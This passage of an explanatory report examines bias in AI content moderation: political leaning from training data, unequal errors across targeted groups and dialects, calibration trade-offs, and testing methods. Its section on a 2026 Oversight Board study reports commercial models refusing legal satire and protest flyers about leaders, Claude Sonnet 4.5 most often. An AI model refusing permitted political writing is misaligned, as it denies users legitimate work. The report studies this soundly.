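A model that consistently interprets the rules in its own way may also have a persistent political leaning. One likely source is its training text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training on partisan news and Reddit posts, then used them to build detectors for hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the hate speech detectors treated attacks on different groups differently, and the misinformation detectors' decisions varied with the political leaning of the news source. Civelli and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they used personas, with errors shifting while accuracy stayed steady.

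Because the researchers chose the partisan text themselves, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that training data can cause uneven moderation. It also shows that text without hateful content, such as ordinary arguments about gun control and abortion, can have this effect. A developer could not filter out all such arguments without excluding political debate. But the models were much smaller than current ones, and the researchers deliberately made the differences in training data large.

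Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three newer families of open models. They drew large samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
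|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, after pretraining | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference examples | OLMo 3, after pretraining | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

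Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The instruction and preference data contained less political text, but that text leaned further left. When Ceron and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels, they found that it missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true imbalance may be larger.

They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared the answers with the stances in the training data on eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already 0.91 to 0.92 before instruction training and rose only to 0.96 afterwards. In this model family at least, the political leaning seems to form mainly in pretraining, so safety alignment is unlikely to have created it.

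The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each figure rests on only eight policy areas. The four pretraining datasets are also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that they have not shown cause and effect.

A model's opinions do not determine its labels. A model can favour open migration and still apply the same standard to insults against people on either side of the issue. The 2023 experiment suggests that leanings can carry over into moderation, but nobody can measure the size of this effect in a current model from its answers to a policy questionnaire.

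### Refusals to criticize governments

Political differences also appear in what models refuse to write. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

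The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, although all the requests came from Australia. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
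| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused far more requests about permissive places than Gemini 3 Pro did but was much more even-handed, so the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of political bias.

The Board could not determine the cause, though training data, safety alignment and deliberate restrictions might all contribute. Restrictive laws cannot fully explain it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The models' own explanations did not reveal the cause either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Xi Jinping "or any other political leader" but produced one about Donald Trump all five times.

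These results concern text the models write themselves. A model that refuses to write a flyer attacking the King of Thailand might still correctly label a user's post attacking him as permitted. Even within the study, the pattern depended on the task. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same leaders and institutions, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. To find out whether its moderation model labels criticism of some governments more strictly, a platform would have to give it similar critical posts about different governments and compare the labels.

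## Unequal errors across targeted groups

Researchers can test directly whether a moderation model protects some groups better than others by changing only the group that a sentence attacks. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, did this with 1.3 million computer-generated sentences about 125 groups, including Muslims, women, immigrants, Republicans, college students and "woke people". Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names a group and adds a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Nearly all then call for action against the group. Every group appears in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference between two groups in a system's average score must come from their names.

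Seven systems scored the sentences between 0 and 1. Some of the largest disagreements were over "woke people" and Christians. Average scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. The table leaves out Mistral Large because the paper gives no figure for its scores on Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.03 |
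| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.07 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.40 |

The gaps between groups within each system are better evidence than the scores themselves, because the systems' scores measure different things. The two moderation services return a confidence score, while the general-purpose models rated severity from 1 to 10. A 0.5 from GPT-4o means roughly "moderate hate speech", so it doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about whether the sentence is hateful. OpenAI's moderation service stands out for how differently it scored the two groups, which may simply reflect a policy that protects religion but not political outlook.

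The systems also disagreed about praise. For positive sentences that used slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise of "alt-right members" at 0.957, and GPT-4o scored it at zero.

None of the sentences has a human label, so the study shows that the choice of system matters a great deal but not which system is wrong. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with people's judgements.

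### Matched sentences with known labels

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used labeled sentences. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detection, and filled each with seven groups in turn. In September 2026 they tested four current models on the resulting sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless items) above 95% on the full test set.

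Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, a gap the earlier figure did not show. The published counts imply a miss rate of about 10% for sentences about women and 1.5% for the rest. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and small or absent for the other two models.

The models' written reasons also differed between groups. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed only for women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it attacked a group, but it cited protected status when the same words were about another group. One of the missed sentences is "I really can't stand women like you." Both this sentence and the version about trans people could fairly be read as personal insults, so the model applied two standards by treating them differently. Giving the models HateCheck's own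 definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap.

When Wang and Song compared identical templates, the apparent differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared. The differences arose because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which models tend to flag, for only some of the groups. An evaluator who compares raw error rates by group can therefore mistake a difference in test items for a difference in how a model treats the groups. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found large gaps between targeted groups, so the problem is not confined to the models Wang and Song tested.

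### The speaker's identity and dialect

When a model fails to flag a post that attacks people, it mainly hurts those people. Wrongly flagging an acceptable post hurts its writer, and whether this happens can depend on who the writer seems to be.

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested four models of the time on 3,000 sentences, with and without markers of the speaker's identity. One kind of marker stated the identity, as in "The Indian person said", and the other rewrote the sentence in a dialect. With GPT-4-turbo, the most stable model, stating an identity flipped about 2% of labels and changing the dialect flipped 8% to 11%. GPT-3.5 changed 20% to 23% of its labels when the dialect changed, and the small Llama-3-8B changed 24% when the speaker was identified as African-American.

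These flip rates alone do not show prejudice against a particular group, since GPT-4-turbo changed more labels for British dialect (10.5%) than for African-American dialect (8.5%). The direction of the changes is more informative, because labels changed from harmless to "hateful" more often with African-American or Jamaican markers than with markers of other dialects.

Some of the dialect effect is also an artefact, because the small language model that wrote the dialect versions sometimes altered the meaning. In one example, it changed a wish to shoot children into a British speaker's wish to give them a "bashing", and the label changed to "not hateful".

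Studies of real posts avoid that problem, though they concern older classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews several of them. Maarten Sap's team found in 2019 that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias was already in the labels. Another team found that Perspective rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because a system that analyses only the words can't distinguish mock insults among friends from real ones.

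### Profanity as a cue

Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless messages and miss abusive ones because they judge a message by its vocabulary. If so, we would expect them to flag harmless swearing and miss politely worded hatred.

*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The table shows error rates when the prompt had no worked examples, averaged over five sets of posts about different groups. The last row shows how often two human annotators disagreed.

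| | Hateful, no profanity: missed | Hateful, profane: missed | Harmless, no profanity: flagged | Harmless, profane: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 87% | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 19% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42% | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 26% | 10% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Human disagreement | 8% | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Every system missed more hateful posts when they contained no profanity and wrongly flagged more harmless posts when they did. Annotators disagreed most about harmless posts with profanity, so a few of those false alarms may come from disputable labels. Such labels are less likely to explain the misses, since annotators rarely disagreed about hateful posts without profanity.

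The posts with and without profanity differ in other ways, so Ye and colleagues also edited English sentences from HateCheck. Adding a swear word to the end of harmless sentences without profanity sharply lowered accuracy, with larger drops for the larger models. Masking the profanity in harmless sentences removed most of the false alarms. Masking it in hateful sentences made the models miss more of them, but this is weaker evidence because some of those sentences may not be hateful without the offensive word.

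Llama Guard 3 was the least affected by profanity in these English tests, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its safety training. There is reason for caution, though, because the table shows that it flagged harmless profanity in the other languages as often as any other system.

### Calibrated overall, overconfident for one group

Good overall calibration can also hide unequal errors across groups. Suppose a model flags 1,000 posts with 80% confidence and 800 of them violate the policy, so it is perfectly calibrated on these posts as a whole. But 100 of the posts mention Muslims, and only 62 of those are violations, perhaps because the model treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of hostility. Among the other 900, 738 are violations, or 82%. The model is therefore overconfident by 18 points on posts that mention Muslims and underconfident by 2 points on the rest. These errors cancel overall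 because the second group is nine times as large.

An evaluator can check for unequal calibration by computing the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for the posts that mention each group. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) did this for a small toxicity classifier trained on news-site comments. The classifier seemed very well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.013, but its ECE on comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups ranged from 0.039 (women) to 0.144 (Jewish people).

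Those gaps are probably larger than the true differences, because small samples inflate the ECE. The test set had only 83 comments mentioning Jewish people, against 18,217 that mentioned no group. If 83 scores were spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.1. The classifier's actual scores cluster near zero, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Surana's confidence intervals do not correct for it, because resampling a small group inflates the ECE in the same way.

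When the classifier labeled every comment, its error rate was 20 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. Automating only the most confident 70% of labels cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the gap for comments mentioning white people was still 11 points. In some of these errors, the classifier flagged comments that condemned racism with high confidence. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to reviewers would leave these errors uncorrected.

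### Fitting calibration group by group

A single temperature cannot fix this because it moves every group's scores in the same way. In the example above, it could improve the scores for posts about Muslims only by making the other 900 scores worse. Surana's best-fitting temperature was 1, which leaves all scores unchanged.

An operator can fit a separate correction for each group if the groups do not overlap, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes, but real groups do overlap. Suppose posts about women and posts about Black people both get scores of 80% when 70% would be right. If the software subtracts ten points for each group, a post about Black women drops to 60%, although 70% may have been correct for it too.

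Multicalibration covers such cases by requiring the scores to be calibrated within every listed group, at every score level, even when one post belongs to several groups. Because the groups overlap, the operator cannot make all the corrections independently (*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, 2024). A common procedure finds the group and score level with the largest error, corrects the scores there, checks every group again and repeats until all the errors are small. This takes many labelled posts because each group needs enough of them at each score level. The operator must also decide in advance which groups to list.

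Changing the training instead can make calibration worse. When Surana gave rare groups more weight in training, the classifier became better at scoring harmless comments that mention a group lower than toxic comments that don't. But the ECE gap for comments mentioning white people tripled to 0.23, and the share of harmless ones scoring above 99% for toxicity rose from none to 3.8%. A second method made calibration about equal across groups, but only by making it poor for all of them.

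### Why calibrated scores leave unequal error rates

Even if a platform calibrates its scores for every group, its error rates will usually differ between groups. Researchers worked out the mathematical reason during a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the software replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

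*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives an equation that links the four quantities in the dispute. In moderation, these are the prevalence of violations among posts about a group (*p*), precision (positive predictive value, PPV), the miss rate (false negative rate, FNR) and the false-alarm rate (false positive rate, FPR).

Out of *N* posts, *pN* are violations, and the model catches (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. It also flags FPR(1 − *p*)*N* permitted posts. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

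$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p}{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p) = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p$$

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's equation:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

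If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different prevalence, their false-alarm rates must differ. The table shows 10,000 posts about each of two groups, with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| Violating posts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 100 |
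| Permitted posts | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | about 1% |

A harmless post about group A is almost five times as likely to be removed as a harmless post about group B. The platform could equalise false-alarm rates at about 1% and keep precision at 80%, but it would then miss 83% of the attacks on group A. It could instead accept a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate for both groups. Precision for group B would then fall to 46%, so most flagged posts about that group would be harmless. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases.

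The equation applies to yes-or-no labels, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for violating posts in both groups, and the same average score for permitted posts in both groups. All three can hold together only if violating posts are equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect.

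The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of a group's violating posts and *x* the average score of its permitted ones. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals the prevalence:

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Suppose a model's scores are calibrated within each of two groups, and violating posts receive an average score of 0.6 in both. Non-violating posts then average 0.10 in a group where 20% of posts are violating and 0.02 in a group where 5% are. These two averages can match only if both groups have the same share of violating posts, or if violating posts average 1, in which case non-violating posts average 0 and the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximate calibration, with approximately equal average scores across groups for both violating and non-violating posts,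 requires approximately equal shares of violating posts or nearly perfect prediction.

### What the results leave open

Requiring equal average scores is stricter than requiring equal error rates at one threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates. In the example, a model could give flagged posts a score of 80% for group A and 46% for group B, and all other posts 5% for group A and 1% for group B. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 40% produces a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate for both groups. A threshold of 50% can't produce those rates for both groups, because a calibrated model can't score a set of posts above 50% when only 46% of them are violations. Calibration and equal error rates therefore conflict most on platforms that remove posts automatically at very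 high confidence.

The conflict is smaller when models are more accurate. With a precision of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, the false-alarm rates in the example would be 0.5% and 0.1%. The ratio between them would stay the same, but far fewer people would have a harmless post removed.

The results also depend on the labels being correct. Chouldechova warns that COMPAS data record only discovered offences, so measured reoffending may differ from the real rate by more in one group than in another. Biased annotation creates the same problem in moderation. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts in some dialect are violations, but annotators wrongly mark another 1,500. The measured prevalence is then 20%, while the true prevalence is 5%. A model with the precision and miss rate in the table would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it flagged 80% of the genuine violations and 80% of the wrongly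 marked posts, its true false-alarm rate would be about 17%. A platform should therefore have people who know the dialect check the labels before it attributes a gap in error rates to prevalence.

Differences in prevalence also cannot explain the misses that Wang and Song found. Each of their templates has the same label for all seven groups, so prevalence is identical across the groups.

### Choosing a standard for moderation

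Calibration within groups matters most when people or software act on the score. A score of 80% might mean that 80% of posts about one group break the rules, but only 62% of posts about another. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that anyone using such scores has a reason to treat the two groups differently. A review queue ordered by them would also waste reviewers' time on posts about the second group. For removals, the related standard is equal precision, which means that a removal is equally likely to be justified whichever group the post concerns.

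The false-alarm rate is the more natural measure for people who write posts. Someone who has broken no rule can reasonably object if their posts are more likely to be removed because they write in a particular dialect or about a group that attracts a lot of abuse, even if most removed posts are violations.

Equal miss rates matter most to the people under attack. Hy4 lets through more abuse of women, but its balanced accuracy does not show this. A platform can reduce such a gap by flagging more posts about the targeted group, but the extra flags will include harmless posts, many of them perhaps written by members of that group.

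A fourth standard, statistical parity, requires the platform to flag the same share of posts about every group. It suits moderation poorly. Because groups A and B in the example receive different amounts of abuse, the platform would have to flag harmless posts about B or ignore attacks on A.

The choice among the first three should depend on what happens after a post is flagged. If the platform only sends flagged posts to reviewers, a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, so good calibration and equal miss rates should take priority. If it deletes them without review, a false alarm harms the writer, and the case for equal false-alarm rates is much stronger.

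## How to test a moderation system before and during use

Before a platform can equalise any error rates, it has to measure them on its own posts, with the prompt and thresholds it will use in practice. In a sound test, the operator fixes the policy and prompt, samples live posts, collects labels from trained people, measures errors and calibration, and then repeats the run with one thing changed at a time.

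### Fix the policy and the prompt

Before looking at results, the operator should write down the exact policy text, prompt, model version and confidence thresholds. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* recommends also recording the number of posts in each prompt, whether the prompt asks for confidence, how much randomness the model uses and the date. These details can change the labels. In that study, asking seven models to state their confidence raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by an average of 2.3 percentage points. A platform that plans to route posts by stated confidence should therefore also ask the model for it when testing.

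If the operator rewrites the prompt after seeing its errors on a set of posts, it needs new posts for the final measurement, because the revised prompt will score better on the posts used to tune it than on others.

### Sample posts that the system left alone

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta samples content it acted on and has people label the sample. This is a reasonable way to measure precision, but it can't reveal violations the system missed, because the sample contains nothing that the system left up.

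Finding misses takes far more labelling. In the introductory example, only 100 of the 94,150 posts the model left unflagged were hateful. Reviewers who labelled 10,000 of the unflagged posts would expect to find about 11 hateful ones, but by chance they could easily find 5 or 17. They would then estimate about 47 misses and a recall of 95% if they found 5, or about 160 misses and a recall of 85% if they found 17.

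The operator can reduce this uncertainty by labelling more of the unflagged posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. If it labels one in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest, each miss it finds in the first group counts as 10 in the estimated total, and each miss in the second counts as 100. It can't skip the low-scoring posts, since some models miss hateful posts with high confidence.

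Appeals are a poor substitute for sampling. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests wrongful removals increased, but it doesn't show what share of removals were wrongful, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

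### Collect several labels for each post

At least two trained reviewers should label each sampled post under the written policy, without seeing the model's answer. Meta sometimes uses two reviewers for its precision samples, with a third to break ties. The operator should also keep each reviewer's label to check calibration.

A change in how reviewers label posts can look like a change in the content on the platform. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed its reviewer training and workflow. An operator can detect this by having reviewers relabel some old posts whenever the training or guidelines change.

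Meta also announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence. This could save a lot of labour, but if the measuring model makes some of the same mistakes as the enforcement model, the measurement will not reveal them. So people still need to label a random part of the sample.

### Measure errors and calibration

With these labels, the operator can estimate precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, weighting each post by how many live posts it represents. The operator should check calibration separately for flagged and unflagged posts, and for posts about each group with enough labeled posts.

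A fairly small test can separate models that differ greatly. When Hu repeatedly drew 50 items from each of the seven Safety-Flag test sets, 350 in all, every draw correctly showed whether each of five models leaned towards false alarms or misses. The ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) was less stable, and its correlation with the full result averaged 0.87. Separating two similar models would require a larger test.

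### Change one thing at a time

The operator then runs the same posts again with a single change. If the operator changes the persona and the wording together, it won't know which one affected the labels.

| Change | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| None | The same prompt, run twice |
| Wording | Two phrasings of the same policy |
| Label order | "A" means "violates", then "B" does |
| Persona | Left-wing, right-wing and one without politics |
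| Named source | A left-wing party, a right-wing party and no source |
| Group attacked | The same sentence about each side's supporters |

The unchanged run shows how many labels flip by chance. Almost any persona changes some labels, so the persona without politics shows how many change for reasons other than politics. When the operator swaps the group attacked, it should use only sentences that the policy treats the same way for every group.

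If *N* is the number of posts, *n*<sub>on</sub> the number that become flagged and *n*<sub>off</sub> the number that stop being flagged, the flip rate *F* and the net shift *D* are

$$F = \frac{n_{\text{on}} + n_{\text{off}}}{N}, \qquad D = \frac{n_{\text{on}} - n_{\text{off}}}{N}$$

The table shows invented results for 200 posts.

| Change | Become flagged | Stop being flagged | Flip rate | Net shift |
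|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0 |
| Reworded policy | 18 | 2 | 10% | +8 points |
| Left-wing persona | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |

The rewording and the persona have the same flip rate, but the rewording makes the model stricter, while the persona leaves the number of flags unchanged. The persona may still do more political damage. If the ten newly flagged posts attack left-wingers and the ten newly permitted ones attack right-wingers, the model has started to protect the left at the right's expense. The operator should report the direction of the flips separately for posts about each side. If the operator has correct labels, it should also count how many flips fixed a mistake and how many caused one.

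The flips can look lopsided by chance. If each of 20 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split of 15 to 5 or more lopsided would occur about 4% of the time, but a split of 18 to 2 would be extremely unlikely.

### How many posts a flip test needs

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error of a flip rate is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{N}}$$

With 200 posts and a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,500 posts. Seven versions of one sentence, each about a different group, should count as one post in the sample size, because a model that misclassifies one version will often misclassify the others.

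Running both prompts on the same posts makes the test much more precise. Suppose a model flags half the posts in a balanced test set. If the operator runs each prompt on a different set of 200 posts, the margin of error on the difference between their flag rates is about 10 percentage points. If the operator runs both prompts on the same 200 posts and the model's decision changes on 10% of them, the margin is about 4 points.

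Flip tests also don't require labeled posts, because they only check whether the model's answer changed. An operator can therefore run them on thousands of live posts and save its reviewers for a smaller sample. The tests should include ordinary posts as well as difficult ones, because the model's answer will probably flip more often on difficult posts.

### Evidence on task design

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, published in September 2026, is the largest recent test of this kind. It kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed and varied the design of the task. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs, and each model ran every design three times. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about the two categories separately or together, in either order, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked for the model's confidence.

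When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed closely (median kappa 0.91). The median fell to 0.76 between designs. Random variation explains little of that fall, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label over the three runs. An operator who only reran their own prompt would have overestimated how stable the labels were.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. Much of that range comes from the choice of model, but design also changes the share when the model stays the same. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of hate speech is 1.7 percentage points. Including the variation between runs and designs raises the margin to 11.4 points.

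The effects were hard to predict. Putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. When judging both categories together, people labelled 6.0 points fewer tweets offensive, while the models labelled 2.7 points more. A platform can't assume that instructions tested on human reviewers will work the same way on a model.

The paper recommends comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same posts, and warns against relying on the model's stated confidence instead. Confidence predicted how often labels would stay the same under a different design better than this warning suggests, with an expected calibration error of only 0.05 to 0.06. But a small average error does not show which labels will change, and the confidence scores themselves fell when tweets shared a prompt. Comparing two designs is a sensible minimum that can reveal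 a problem, but not its full extent.

### Evidence on wording and label order

Hu tested a reworded policy and swapped answer letters on four small models and three test sets. The table shows some of the results, with the false-alarm rate before the miss rate. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and Ethics describes everyday conduct.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
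|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 9% / 16% | 5% / 25% | 14% / 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12% / 47% | 20% / 25% | 12% / 51% |

Hu summarises the results by whether a model leaned towards false alarms or misses. Rewording preserved the lean in 11 of the 12 combinations, and swapping the letters preserved it in eight. This summary understates the effect of rewording. Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell by half when Hu reworded the policy, but the result counts as stable because false alarms still outnumbered misses. OLMo on XSTest is the only combination that counts as a reversal, although the changes there were smaller.

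Swapping the two answer letters made OLMo go from flagging almost nothing on Ethics to flagging almost everything, so at least 70% of its labels must have flipped. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive, but testing for this effect is so simple that there is little reason to skip it. An operator who finds it can run both orders and average the probabilities, which takes twice the compute.

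### Posts that mix languages

Many people mix two languages when they write, often with improvised spelling. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (June 2026), Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan tested how this affects the action a platform takes. They used software to translate 3,017 labelled English texts into a mixture of Tamil and English, and into Tamil alone. Using thresholds they had set on English texts, their system allowed texts with a hate score below 3.1%, flagged those above 80% and sent the rest to reviewers.

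| Version | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged | Sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil and English | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The system treated the English and mixed-language versions differently for 26.5% of the texts, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Most changes were towards stricter treatment of the mixed version. Among harmless texts that went to reviewers in English, the system flagged 28% in the mixed version and allowed 2%. For example, it allowed the English version of a harmless text that described Pacific Islanders as an indigenous racial group, but flagged the mixed version. The system allowed fewer hateful texts in the mixed version, but people who mix languages would wait longer for decisions and lose more harmless posts.

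A low flip rate is not enough on its own. HateBERT, a second detector in the study, had a flip rate of zero because it sent both versions of every text to reviewers and so automated nothing.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a text to reviewers whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced the share of harmless mixed texts flagged to 4.6% and the share of hateful ones allowed to 0.3%, but raised the share sent to reviewers to 35.5%. A platform would first need to translate each post, and the study did not measure the cost or errors of that step.

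The main detector was mBERT, an older and much smaller model than those platforms are now adopting, and it was trained to detect hate using only English texts, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current language models. The method is still useful because it tests the final action and keeps the meaning roughly constant. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the generated texts, mostly for distorted meaning or poor quality, and a platform that generates its own versions should expect to do the same.

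### Keep testing after launch

A system that passes these tests can still perform differently later if the developer updates the model, an engineer edits the prompt or people start writing differently. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly tests could easily miss such a short episode.

Two routine checks would cover most of these changes. The operator can run a fixed set of posts through the system every day and compare the flip rate with its usual level. A sudden rise means something in the model, prompt or hosting has changed. The fixed set doesn't include new slang or forms of abuse, so the operator also needs to label a fresh random sample regularly, perhaps every month.

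### What Meta discloses

Meta's public figures cover only part of such a test. Its latest enforcement report gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, averaged globally across policies and languages. Meta also publishes prevalence, which gives some idea of how much violating content people still see, but it does not publish recall.

In March, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people had posted in a quarter. This sounds much better than a precision of 91%, but both can be true, mainly because most content never breaks a rule. If people posted 200 billion items and Meta acted on 1 billion of them with 91% precision, it would make 90 million mistakes, or 0.045% of all items.

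Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests, its new systems caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta does not give the number of posts tested or the original error rate, so the fall could be from 10% to under 4% or from 1% to under 0.4%. The company says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and checks accuracy and fairness before deployment, but it does not publish the benchmarks or the results.

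Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The models may well have contributed to the fall, but Meta had said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence, so a change in measurement could explain part of it.

In March, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) called in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* for regular audits of actual performance. They also asked Meta to publish the results of its testing across cultures and conflict zones, including attempts to make the models fail. The Board has since had confidential access to Meta's language-model enforcement system. In October it invited public comments on how to test and audit such systems, but it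 has not yet published its guidance. Its requests cover bias and the routing of posts to people, but not calibration or the effect of political personas and source names.

### What European law requires

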